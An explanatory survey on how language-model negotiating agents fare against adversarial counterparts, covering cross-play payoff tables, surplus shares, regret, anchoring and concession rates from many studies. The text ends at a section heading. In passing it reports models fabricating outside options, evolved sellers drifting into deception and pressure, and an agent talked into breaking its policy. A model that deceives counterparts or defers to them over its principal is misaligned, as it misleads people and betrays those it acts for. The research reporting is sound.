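# How language-model negotiators hold up against adversarial counterparts, and whether deferential agents are exploited

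## Bargaining between AI agents and what counts as exploitation

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which software makes and answers the offers. Researchers have studied it since the 1990s, for most of that time using hand-written strategies. Since about 2023, many have used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can argue and plead in ordinary language as well as name a price. An AI agent, here a language model with some software around it, acts over several turns for a person or firm, called its principal. The other side in the negotiation is the agent's counterpart, which may be a human or another agent. A counterpart is adversarial if it tries to gain at the agent's expense through pressure, rigidity or deceit.

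Companies already use such agents. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google announced in April 2025, lets one firm's agent find another firm's agent and negotiate with it. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, count more than 150 organisations that have adopted it, including PayPal. The protocol specifies how agents exchange messages but doesn't guarantee that the deal is good for either principal, so the habits of the underlying models shape the contracts.

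One worry about those habits is that an agent that concedes whenever someone pressures it will lose to anyone who does so. This is hard to test because "losing" and "conceding" can each mean several things, some of them harmless.

### How an agent bargains

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, built a fairly typical arena. Before the talks begin, each agent reads a system prompt, which gives its role, the item for sale, a private price limit and the formula for its gain. The seller posts a listing price, the buyer answers, and the two take turns for up to ten rounds. On each turn, an agent first writes out reasoning that its counterpart never sees, then can send a message, make a binding offer, accept or reject the current offer, look up past market prices, or quit. Separating offers from messages matters because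 "could you do 80?" might be a bid or just a question in free conversation, and nobody can work out who gained from a deal without knowing which.

*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler version with two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and printed some of the conversations. In one of them, the seller's private minimum was $1,000 and the buyer's private maximum was $1,100. The seller opened at $2,000. The buyer refused without naming a price, and the seller dropped to $1,500, noting privately that a large concession would show willingness. The buyer bid $1,000, the seller refused, and the buyer raised its bid to $1,050. The seller could have accepted this, but it asked for $1,200 because it reasoned that more might be available. A single move rarely shows what sort of negotiator made it. This seller looked weak when it dropped its price by $500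 and got nothing in return, but not when it held out for more than $1,050.

The rest of the vocabulary needs only one example. Suppose a seller will take no less than 60 for a used bicycle, and a buyer will pay no more than 100. Those limits are their reservation prices. Each limit normally follows from an outside option, which is what a party gets if no deal is made: perhaps a shop down the road sells the same bicycle for 100, so the buyer has no reason to pay more here. The prices from 60 to 100 form the bargaining range, and the 40 between them is the surplus that a deal creates. A side's surplus share is the fraction of that 40 it captures. For the buyer, with its limit *b*, the seller's limit *s* and the price *p*, the share is

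(*b* − *p*) / (*b* − *s*).

At a price of 92, the buyer gets (100 − 92) / 40, or 20%, and the seller gets the other 80%. At 80, they split it evenly. A price of 105 exceeds the buyer's limit, so the buyer ends up 5 worse off than if it had walked away, while the seller is 45 better off. In most experiments, as in most real haggling, neither side knows the other's limit, so neither knows how wide the range is or whether there is one.

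### Three ways to lose

The mildest loss is a poor split inside the range. The buyer who pays 92 is still better off than with no deal, and has lost only relative to what it could have got by bargaining differently. A low share doesn't by itself show exploitation. If the seller had another buyer willing to pay 91, then 92 was about the best price available and the buyer wasn't exploited. An agent is exploited when a counterpart gains at its expense through behaviour that the agent's own policy makes profitable. For example, a buyer that raises its bid every time it hears "no" makes it profitable to keep saying "no", and a seller who notices will do so.

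A deal worse than the outside option, such as the bicycle at 105, needs no such comparison, because the buyer could always have walked away. This loss also seems to be the easiest to prevent, at least when the limit is a number in the prompt. Early versions of Deng and colleagues' agents sometimes treated their minimum as a target price, but this almost stopped once the instructions stressed that the minimum was absolute. Bergemann and colleagues tested five models with a prompt that required agents to check their limit before every decision. The agents broke their limits in under 1% of negotiations where a good deal was possible. Where no price could suit both sides, buyers broke theirs in at most 0.4% of cases and sellers in up to 2.3%. However, real outside options aren't always written down, and they can change. If the shop cuts its price to 85 during the talks, a deal at 92 is still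 within the written limit of 100, but it costs the buyer 7 more than buying from the shop.

A deal can also rest on a false belief that the counterpart planted. The seller of the bicycle might invent the rival bidder at 91, and a buyer who believes the lie would pay 92 and think the bad split was unavoidable. Or the seller might hide a cracked frame that makes the bicycle worth only 80 to this buyer. At a price of 92, the log would still show a 20% share for the buyer, but the buyer would have lost 12 and should have refused the deal.

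Language-model negotiators sometimes make false claims. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), some models fabricated outside options, o4-mini most of all. *EvoEmo* (2025) used an evolutionary procedure to select sellers purely for their payoff, with no penalty for how they earned it, and the sellers drifted into psychological pressure and mild deception. Agents can also be credulous. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) describes a study of an agent that screened sales leads. The agent nearly always accepted the assertions of a sales representative with an interest in the answer, even when the company's own records contradicted them.

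### Deference, cooperation and incompetence

A deferential agent gives ground because the counterpart asks or presses, without getting something in return. The same review of earlier work describes a clear example, in which a self-interested user talked a customer-service agent into an exception its policy forbade. A cooperative agent may concede a good deal in pursuit of joint gain, but it may well retaliate if the other side cheats. An incompetent agent concedes because it miscalculates, and would hold firm if it understood its position.

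A deferential buyer, an incompetent buyer and a cooperative buyer can all pay 92 for the same bicycle. The deferential buyer raises its bid each time the seller refuses. The incompetent buyer treats the seller's opening price of 150 as evidence of what bicycles cost, so it considers 92 a bargain. The cooperative buyer deliberately pays extra because the seller includes repairs worth 15 to the buyer.

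The distinction matters because a remedy for one of these cases does little for the others. If the incompetent buyer is told to be tougher, it will hold out for the wrong price. Better arithmetic won't help the deferential buyer, whose arithmetic may already have been correct. The cooperative buyer needs a remedy only if the repairs never arrive, and then it needs a way to stop cooperating. If the buyer paid because of an invented rival bidder, someone has to check the claim, since neither toughness nor better arithmetic would show that it was false.

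Agents may get bad deals through incompetence rather than deference. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents bargain over several attributes of a deal at once. Agents that received information about the other side's preferences modelled them accurately and early but mostly failed to use them. They made moves that suited the counterpart without claiming anything on the points that mattered to themselves. Opening offers shaped the final deals more than the actual values did. The researchers then required agents to name what they wanted in exchange before each concession, a direct remedy for deference. Individual turns looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. This is some evidence that deference wasn't the only problem, though efficiency measures joint gains and could miss a shift of money from one side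 to the other.

Total gains can also completely hide an agent's softness. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), groups of three traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. In the medium-difficulty version, groups of language-model agents reached 62% of the largest possible gain and groups of humans reached 59%, but they bargained quite differently. The models, particularly GPT-4o, proposed cautious trades that left the other players a substantial part of the gain, and they accepted most of the offers they received. Humans rejected more of each other's proposals. Because every group contained only one type of player, the study did not test how much GPT-4o would lose by being this generous to two hard bargainers.

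### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest game in which one player can gain by exploiting the other's generosity. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the usual version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but if both players defect for that reason, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating.

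In a repeated game, a player can respond to the other player's earlier defections. Over ten rounds, a player that always cooperates scores 0 against one that always defects, which scores 50. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against the constant defector, it is exploited only in the first round and loses 9 to 14. Against a constant cooperator, it earns the full 30 points. Tit-for-tat won the computer tournaments of such rules that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

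Tit-for-tat's reputation has since declined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) notes that it came only fourteenth of fifty in a later tournament that closely copied Axelrod's. It also copes badly with mistakes, since one misread move can lead two tit-for-tat players to take turns punishing each other. A more generous version, which forgives about a quarter of defections, avoids most of that. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) builds on a more general point that still holds, which is that rational opponents will exploit an unconditional cooperator, and a robust agent stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other side won't cooperate.

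Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which language models played this game against classic strategies and higher-scoring players multiplied. When each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, GPT-4o mini cooperated 95.7% of the time and died out, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2.2% of the time and grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. With a 10% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini's cooperation served it well enough, and it grew from two copies to three. They ran each tournament only once. Tit-for-tat also died out in the tournament with the 75% chance. Reciprocity needs further rounds to work, and there may be none in a one-off purchase.

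Haggling over a price differs from this game because, inside the bargaining range, whatever one side gains the other loses, and because the usual punishment, walking away, leaves both without a deal. The encyclopedia describes a closer variant in which players may also opt out for a middling payoff. The best reply to a defector is then to opt out rather than defect.

The repeated game shows that cooperating often is different from being deferential. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). Claude Opus 4.6 played close to tit-for-tat, cooperating 92.8% of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated much less overall, but did so more often after a defection (22.2%)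 than after cooperation (14.3%), which rewarded its opponents for defecting.

Affonso also concludes, on weaker evidence, that cooperative models demand no less in bargaining games. The supporting figures come from games that paired different models, and the models that cooperate around 70% of the time did not play in them. Elsewhere in the same data, Anthropic's models, which include all of the most cooperative ones, demand less than OpenAI's newest.

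### The suspicion under test

Developers tune chat models partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. As a result, models learn to tell users what they want to hear, a habit called sycophancy. *Loyal Agents* (2026) cites evidence that sycophancy grows when a user keeps up misleading pressure over many turns. Training models to be helpful and agreeable may also make them bad at resisting a counterpart who pushes in a negotiation. Albayaydh and Zhao offer this as a "candidate mechanistic explanation" for agents that concede too early, distinct from a failure of reasoning. Bergemann and colleagues likewise blame training that rewards "fluency and agreeableness". Neither group compared a model before and after the training it suspects, so this causal explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

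There are decent reasons to doubt that language-model negotiators are deferential enough to be exploited. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* reports that recent benchmark results indicate weaker sycophancy in the newest models. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperates, although it was built with the same broad methods as other models. Deng and colleagues' agents, which were instructed to be aggressive and patient, made deals in about 92% of cases, at prices that differed from the midpoint of the range by around 9% of its width. This suggests that neither side gave in easily, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because two equally soft negotiators would also meet near the middle.

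Whether a deferential agent is exploited probably depends on whom it defers to. Sycophancy research mostly measures deference to the user, who in a negotiation is the principal, and an agent that defers to its principal should defend the principal's limit. But the counterpart's messages arrive in the same stream of text as the principal's instructions, and a model that learned to satisfy whoever is talking may not distinguish the two. If deference to the counterpart leads to exploitation, agents should concede more when a counterpart pushes harder without a new fact or better offer, and this effect should be larger in more agreeable models. An agent that is simply bad at bargaining should do about as badly against a counterpart that states its price once and waits as against one that keeps pushing.

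## How cross-play tests measure exploitation

In self-play, an agent bargains only with copies of itself, so it never meets a counterpart that pushes harder than it does. If it concedes easily, so does the other side, and they settle near the middle. In cross-play, the agent negotiates with different agents, some of which may be stubborn or dishonest, so its concessions can start to cost it money.

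### The payoff table

In a cross-play test, the researcher pairs every agent in a group with every other agent and with a copy of itself. Each pair plays every scenario in a set twice, swapping the roles of buyer and seller, because some scenarios favour one side. The researcher then tabulates each agent's average earnings against each counterpart, counting a failed negotiation as the value of the agent's outside option. An arena that separates binding offers from messages, like that of Bergemann and colleagues, lets software do this scoring.

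Suppose three agents bargain over a pie worth 100, and each side gets 20 if there is no deal. Soft agrees to whatever the counterpart insists on. Firm wants an even split and walks away from anything much worse. Hard demands 85 and never moves. Soft and Firm split the pie 50/50, both with themselves and with each other. Hard gets 85 from Soft, which is left with 15. Firm walks away from Hard, and two Hard agents deadlock, so in both cases each side gets 20. Each row gives one agent's payoffs:

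| | Against Soft | Against Firm | Against Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soft** | 50 | 50 | 15 |
| **Firm** | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| **Hard** | 85 | 20 | 20 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds the self-play results. Soft and Firm both score 50 there, so self-play gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Hard looks like a failure in self-play.

Each row shows how one agent fares against different counterparts. Soft drops from 50 to 15 when it meets Hard, and would have done better to walk away.

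The best response to a counterpart is the agent that earns the most in that counterpart's column. Hard is the best response to Soft, earning 85 instead of 50. It is a bad response to Firm, and against another Hard it earns only as much as Firm does. The first column also shows exploitation as the previous section defined it, because a Firm counterpart could gain 35 by switching to Hard against Soft, and Soft would lose the same amount. If the counterpart made the same switch against another Firm agent, each would lose 30.

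Whether Hard earns more than Firm depends on how many opponents are Soft. If a fraction *x* are Soft and the rest are Firm, Hard earns 85*x* + 20(1 − *x*) on average, while Firm earns 50 regardless, so Hard does better once *x* exceeds about 46%. Below that, the Firm agents give the Soft ones some protection by making Hard less profitable than Firm. This calculation assumes that Hard can't tell whom it is facing. A counterpart that can recognise Soft agents will be Hard with them and Firm with everyone else, so it gains from exploiting even a single Soft agent.

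### An early test with language models

*Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) is an early cross-play study of language models. In a typical game, a landlord and a tenant negotiated a rent between $500 and $1,500, and sometimes a second term such as the length of the lease. Each agent saw only its own payoffs, and both scored zero if they didn't agree within ten rounds. Every model played both sides and both starting positions.

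When rent was the only issue, whatever the landlord gained, the tenant lost. A model playing itself therefore had to average exactly half the payoff in the deals it made, however well it bargained. Self-play could measure only how often the model reached a deal, and that rate changed when it played other models. Anthropic's Claude 2 reached deals in 88% of these games against itself but 55% against other models, while Cohere's Command reached deals in 10% against itself and 52% against others.

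GPT-4 was the most capable of the five models, but when it played GPT-3.5 in purely competitive cross-play games, it got 43% of the payoff and GPT-3.5 got 57%. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 was the worse bargainer, because GPT-4 averaged only about 15 runs per setting and 43% is little more than one standard error below an even split. GPT-3.5's 68% against Command is more convincing. GPT-4 did better in games where both sides could gain, and it made the most valuable single-issue deals of any model, though it also made the fewest.

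These models are long obsolete, and a newer test suggests the opposite. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran over 5,000 games with more than 30 models. More capable agents increased the total gain but also took more from weaker counterparts.

### Deal rates and surplus shares

An agent's share of the surplus is a more useful measure of exploitation than how often it makes a deal, which is the easiest thing to count but a poor guide to whether it is exploited. Soft makes a deal with everyone, including Hard, which leaves it with 15. In the example, 60 is left to divide once each side has its 20, so a payoff of 50 is a share of (50 − 20) / 60, or 50%. Soft's share against Hard is (15 − 20) / 60, or −8%.

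Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, measured both for 13 models with a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. They replaced the usual language-model counterpart with a simulator. The simulator sets its prices with formulas based on a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a stance that can be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. A language model (GPT-5.2) only puts the simulator's decisions into words. Because every agent faces the same simulator in the same 1,800 negotiations, differences in results come from the agents.

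Nearly all the models made a deal when one was possible, but their shares of the surplus varied widely. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of these negotiations and captured 52% of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and captured 69%. The overall share is the deal rate multiplied by the average share in completed deals. GLM-5.1 captured more per deal than Claude Opus 4.6 (72% against 70%) but closed fewer deals, so its overall share was slightly lower. GPT-4o-mini closed only 52% and captured 19%, about half as much as a simple script that gave up 30% of its remaining room with each offer.

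For comparison, the researchers used the simulator's formulas to compute the policy that would earn the most on average. Where a deal was possible, all the models except GPT-4o-mini earned 57% to 77% as much as this policy, counting failed negotiations as zero.

Counting deals that are worse than an agent's outside option catches a more blatant failure. When no price could suit both sides, 12 of the 13 models never agreed to a deal, and the other agreed 0.17% of the time. But an agent can pass this test and still make every deal at the worst price it can accept.

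TERMS-Bench comes fairly close to a direct test of deference. Some of its simulated counterparts follow similar pricing rules but differ in whether their messages reveal their stance. All 13 models captured less of the surplus when the messages were revealing, by between 1 and 6 percentage points, even though the extra information should have helped them, if anything. The researchers think a warm tone led the agents to concede too much, while pressure made their behaviour brittle. This supports the suspicion that wording alone can affect how these models bargain. But the loss is small compared with how far the models fall short of the computed optimum, so tone probably explains only a minor part of their poor bargaining.

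Most models also captured the least surplus from the simulator's adversarial version, which bargains hard and sends pressuring messages. Part of that drop would occur with any negotiator, because an aggressive counterpart offers less. The adversary also follows fixed rules and doesn't look for an agent's particular weaknesses, so a good score against it doesn't guarantee a good score against a counterpart that does.

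### Regret and equilibrium

An agent's regret is how much less it earns than the best available strategy against the same opponents. Against Hard, Soft earns 15 and Firm earns 20, so Soft's regret is 5. An agent also has regret when it makes a fair deal with an opponent it could have exploited. Firm's regret against Soft is 35, because it could have earned 85 by being Hard.

An agent's regret depends on which opponents it faces. Averaging over every agent in the table gives equal weight to opponents that nobody sensible would use, and an agent can score well just by beating those. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of agent as a meta-game in which each principal picks one agent from the table. They compute an equilibrium, a mix of agents such that no principal could earn more by switching, and measure each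 agent's regret against that mix.

They tried this on 14 trained agents (none of them language models) and three simple ones, which negotiated over a pool of items worth 10 points in total to each side. One simple agent, Tough, never accepted an offer and always proposed whatever was best for itself. Another, called Soft like the agent in the example, accepted everything. Tough was the best response to Soft, but which of them had more regret depended on the cost of delay:

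| | No cost of delay | Delay shrinks payoffs and may end the talks |
|---|---|---|
| Regret of Soft | 3.19 | 1.92 |
| Regret of Tough | 1.80 | 4.54 |

All the trained agents had less regret than either of them in both versions. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues) applies the same kind of analysis to language-model agents.

An agent's regret at an equilibrium can fail to show that it is soft. In the pie example, a population of only Firm agents is an equilibrium, because nobody can earn more than 50 there. Soft earns 50 there too, so it has no regret. A population of only Hard agents is also an equilibrium, and there Soft has a regret of 5. When there are several equilibria, Li and Wellman use the one that mixes the agents most evenly. Here that is 46% Soft and 54% Firm, the mix at which all three agents earn 50 and none has any regret.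 The measure describes how an agent does against sensible opponents, which in this example don't include Hard, the agent that would exploit Soft.

Another approach is to calculate how fully rational players would behave and see how far an agent departs from this. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, does so in auctions, markets and public goods games, where theory gives an exact equilibrium. It also sets the agents against rational and adversarial opponents. The paper reports that the agents conceded too much, that anchors and strategic pressure worked on them, and that they often reached inefficient outcomes in simple games.

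Results against adversarial opponents bear most directly on exploitation. Departing from equilibrium isn't necessarily a mistake, because an equilibrium strategy is only guaranteed to be a best response if the other players follow the equilibrium too. For example, in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) entered a rule-based agent in a bargaining competition that scored each payoff by its percentile among earlier players' payoffs in the same position. In theory, whoever makes the last offer has the advantage, so when the opponent had the last offer, their agent opened by asking for less than half. Most players would have settled for an even split, so the agent conceded too much. When they replayed 4,000 logged games from each of three periods, an agent that used equilibrium strategy alone did much worse than the final version. It scored 5 to 8 percentile points lower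 even in replays where the logs fixed every opponent's moves.

### The worst case

In a zero-sum game such as poker, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent trying to win as much as possible would play the same way as one trying to do the most harm. Game theorists can therefore define exploitability clearly, as how far a strategy's payoff against its most damaging opponent falls below what perfect play would guarantee.

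Bargaining isn't like this, since both sides can lose at once. The most damaging thing a counterpart can do to an agent that respects its own limit is to refuse every deal. Firm and Hard both get 20 in that case, so the worst case doesn't distinguish them, and the counterpart has hurt itself too. A more realistic adversary maximises its own payoff. It can get 85 from Soft, 50 from Firm and 20 from Hard. By this standard Hard is the safest agent of the three, even though it makes no deal with two of them. How the agents rank depends on the measure:

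| | Soft | Firm | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff against itself | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Average payoff against all three | 38 | 40 | 42 |
| Lowest payoff against any of the three | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Regret when all opponents are Firm | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Regret when all opponents are Hard | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Most that any of the three earns against it | 85 | 50 | 20 |

Researchers can also train an opponent to beat a particular agent. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) did this by training one language model to play classic games against another that stayed fixed. The trained model earned significantly more than its target. This method can reveal weaknesses that ready-made opponents would miss. For example, Soft might have accepted 5, but Hard never asked it to. The result is only a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is, because an attack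 may fail only because the training was too short. As with Hard, researchers also have to consider the opponent's payoff alongside the agent's own.

A deeper difficulty is that people can disagree about what a fair deal would have been. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) discuss a game in which two players must choose the same one of two arrangements or get nothing. One arrangement pays them 4 and 1, which is the larger total, and the other pays them 2 each, which is better for whoever is worse off. A player who accepts 1 might be exploited or might simply care about the total. An agent that adapts to its counterpart's idea of fairness will avoid many deadlocks, but it also gives the counterpart a reason to claim whichever idea of fairness benefits it most. Stastny and colleagues consider this trade-off between exploitability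 and reliable cooperation fundamental. If they are right, we can't determine which agent is better from a single measure of exploitability.

### What can distort the results

The simplest problem in cross-play tests is that a model's score can depend on its role and on who moves first. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tournament run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle in which 39 models play ten games, including bargaining. The first proposer has a small advantage in bargaining, which the organisers can correct for by replaying the same random set-up with the models swapped. Averaging over the two roles removes the bias, but it can also hide the fact that an agent buys well but sells poorly, which matters to a firm that only sells.

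Chance is a bigger problem than many studies allow for. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* that the number of detectable differences between models stops changing after about 150 runs per pairing. They tested one-round games and fairly small models, so the figure for haggling may be different. But Plomecka and colleagues averaged only about 40 bargaining games per pair, and Davidson and colleagues ran fewer. The tournament organisers stop scheduling a pair once its ranking is clear. This saved a smaller share of games in bargaining than in any other game, which suggests that bargaining results are unusually hard to separate.

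The make-up of the pool can change the ranking. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulated a freight market in which carriers and shippers negotiated prices, and a matching procedure then decided who worked with whom. One carrier agent, trained only in isolated negotiations, beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce and it had to compete for them, the share of negotiations in which it got a match fell from 62% to 16%. A tough agent also fared worse in the game of chicken in Mammadli and colleagues' study, where both players do very badly if neither swerves. IBM's Granite 4.1 8B refused to swerve 96% of the time and scored 70 out of 100, while the smaller and larger versions of the same model always swerved and scored about 87.

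An agent can affect which mixes are equilibria even if nobody uses it. Without Hard, every mix of Soft and Firm in the example is an equilibrium. Adding Hard rules out mixes with more than 46% Soft, although the remaining mixes don't include Hard. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reports a related effect in payoff tables for 13 language models. The paper assumes a regulator that picks the market rules with the fairest or most efficient equilibrium. Adding a model to the table sometimes led the regulator to change the rules, which helped one side and hurt the other, even though neither side then used the new model.

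Leaderboards distort the results further by reducing each agent to one number. *SocialGym* (2026) points out that Elo and similar ratings assume the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings. That assumption fails if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Rankings also may not carry over from one group of opponents to another. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of a card game, 20 trained agents' ranks against each other had almost no relation to their ranks against two language models (a correlation of −0.12). Counting wins is worse still in bargaining, because it treats a 20–20 breakdown and a 50–50 deal as the same draw. In the example, Hard would top a table of wins and draws because it beat Soft and drew with Firm.

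Finally, cross-play results go out of date quickly. During the tournament that Plomecka and colleagues describe, 16 models joined the 23 from the first release, and developers retired six models before those models had played all the newcomers. Claude Opus 4.6, which captured the most surplus in TERMS-Bench, was 27th of 39 in the tournament's overall ranking, though that ranking also covers chess and poker. Keeping the rankings current is expensive. The organisers spent about $1.4 million on model calls, and would have spent $3.8 million had they not skipped games between clearly unequal models. A fixed simulator like the one in TERMS-Bench is cheaper to maintain, since a new model needs to play only the simulator and researchers can compare its score directly with older ones. But developers can tune a model to the simulator's behaviour, which may raise its score without making it harder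 to exploit elsewhere.

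## What quick concessions cost in price bargaining

Language models usually concede in steps, unlike Soft in the payoff table, which gives in all at once. When price is the only issue, researchers can measure each step. In most of these experiments the seller names the first price, so the buyer has to decide how much weight to give it.

### From the opening price to the final one

Suppose a seller asks 150 for an item but would accept 50, and the buyer can pay up to 100. Any price between 50 and 100 suits both, but the buyer doesn't know the seller's limit and has heard only the asking price. If it treats 150 as a sign of what the item is worth, it will bid more than it otherwise would have. The opening price then acts as an anchor, an offer that pulls later offers towards itself.

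The buyer bids 60 and the seller refuses. Bergemann and colleagues describe what the buyer does next by its concession rate, the fraction of its remaining surplus that it gives up per round:

(next offer − current offer) / (reservation price − current offer).

If a buyer with a limit of 100 raises its offer from 60 to 80, it gives up 20 of the 40 it could still have gained, a concession rate of 0.5. The table shows two buyers that start at 60. Their rates, 0.67 and 0.47, are the highest and lowest averages the researchers measured among buyers.

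| | Rate 0.67 | Rate 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening bid | 60 | 60 |
| Second bid | 86.8 | 78.8 |
| Third bid | 95.6 | 88.8 |
| Fourth bid | 98.6 | 94.0 |

Neither buyer ever offers more than its limit, but after *n* raises, a buyer with concession rate *c* has (1 − *c*)ⁿ of the original gap between its offer and its limit left. After two raises, the faster-conceding buyer has 11% of its gap left and the slower one has 28%.

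A buyer that raises its bid from 60 to 86.8 after one refusal can evidently pay much more than 60, so the seller has a reason to refuse again. If the seller accepts the second bid, the faster buyer gets 26% of the surplus and the slower one gets 42%. If the seller holds out for the third, the shares fall to 9% and 22%. Each buyer's raises shrink by a constant proportion, and a seller who assumed this could calculate either buyer's limit from three bids. By then, though, the faster buyer has already offered 95.6 and has little surplus left to lose.

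The evidence is strongest for the effect of the anchor and weakest for the seller's inference.

### The pull of a high opening

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested anchoring by changing only the agents' instructions. They took 161 products from online listings, gave the buyer and seller different target prices, and ran 322 negotiations per condition. In one condition, they told the seller to open above its target price. In another, they also warned the buyer that the seller would do this. The buyer and seller both used the same model, which was GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3 or Qwen2.5.

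The instruction raised the final price with all four models, by an average of 26% to 44% of the gap between the buyer's and seller's target prices. In one example, the buyer hoped to rent an apartment for $1,530 and the seller wanted $2,550. They settled on $2,150 when the seller opened at $2,550, and on $2,450 when the seller opened at $2,750. The extra $200 in the opening price added $300 to the final price.

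After paying more, this buyer rated the process and the relationship more highly in a questionnaire. Buyers were more satisfied after the high opening in 32 of the 50 GPT-4o negotiations the researchers examined. They suggest that the buyer treated the seller's retreat from an inflated price as a success. If so, a principal can't judge a deal by asking its agent how good it was.

Warning the buyer recovered only part of the loss, from about a sixth with GPT-4o to about half with Qwen2.5. Models that reason at length before answering did better. QwQ, which is built on Qwen2.5, lost about a third less than Qwen2.5 without a warning and nothing with one. OpenAI's o1 lost as much as GPT-4o without a warning, but noticeably less with one. All of these models are old, but the comparison suggests that anchoring is partly a failure of reasoning and that longer reasoning can correct it if the buyer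 is warned.

Either side can anchor the price with its first offer. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), higher opening offers from the seller generally led to higher final prices, and the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer.

### The Yale tournament

Bergemann and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They tested five models from 2025, all since superseded: DeepSeek-V3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which makes 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 consumer-goods listings, for 15,000 negotiations in total. A deal that suited both sides was possible for only 400 of the 600 listings.

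These are the buyers' results where a deal was possible, averaged over all five sellers. The surplus share covers completed deals only.

| Buyer | First bid below asking price by | Concession rate | Surplus share | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39% | 0.47 | 47.2% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 0.51 | 44.9% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% | 0.52 | 35.1% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 0.53 | 34.1% | 94.0% |
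| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 0.67 | 24.3% | 86.4% |

Across all five buyers, the more slowly a buyer conceded, the more surplus it captured and the more deals it made. Gemini 2.5 Flash captured the least surplus and made the fewest deals. Its first bids were in the middle of the five, although the researchers describe it as cautious from the start. It fell behind after those bids, and its negotiations were the shortest of any buyer's, averaging 5.7 rounds against 7.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

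Flash's low deal rate is surprising, because an agent that gives in quickly should at least reach agreement. The researchers report that it walked away more often. A plausible explanation, which they didn't test, is that a buyer conceding at 0.67 runs out of room after two or three raises. If the seller is still coming down from a high opening price, the buyer has almost nothing more to offer and quits a negotiation that a more patient buyer would have completed.

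Flash also did worst on cheap items. Its share was 17% in the fifth of listings with the lowest buyer limits and 30% in the fifth with the highest, while o3's stayed between 44% and 50% throughout. The researchers interpret this to mean that a wide bargaining range makes up for poor tactics.

The sellers' results look quite different:

| Seller | Opening price as a multiple of its limit | Concession rate | Surplus share | Deal rate |
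|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.06 | 0.43 | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.97 | 0.50 | 49.6% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.07 | 0.52 | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.14 | 0.54 | 57.6% | 94.9% |
| o3 | 3.04 | 0.55 | 77.0% | 95.6% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times the lowest price it could accept, then lowered its price faster than any other seller. It captured the most surplus and closed the most deals, so opening high didn't lose it deals in this tournament.

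The price the seller got depended heavily on the buyer. It took 88% of the surplus from Flash, 71% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 68% from a copy of itself, although the items and the buyers' limits were the same each time. The researchers call this price discrimination, which means charging each customer as much as that customer will pay. They say the seller finds this amount by starting high and watching how the buyer responds.

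Flash got 30% of the surplus when buying from a copy of itself but 12% when buying from o3, so testing it only in self-play would have understated the problem.

### What five models can show

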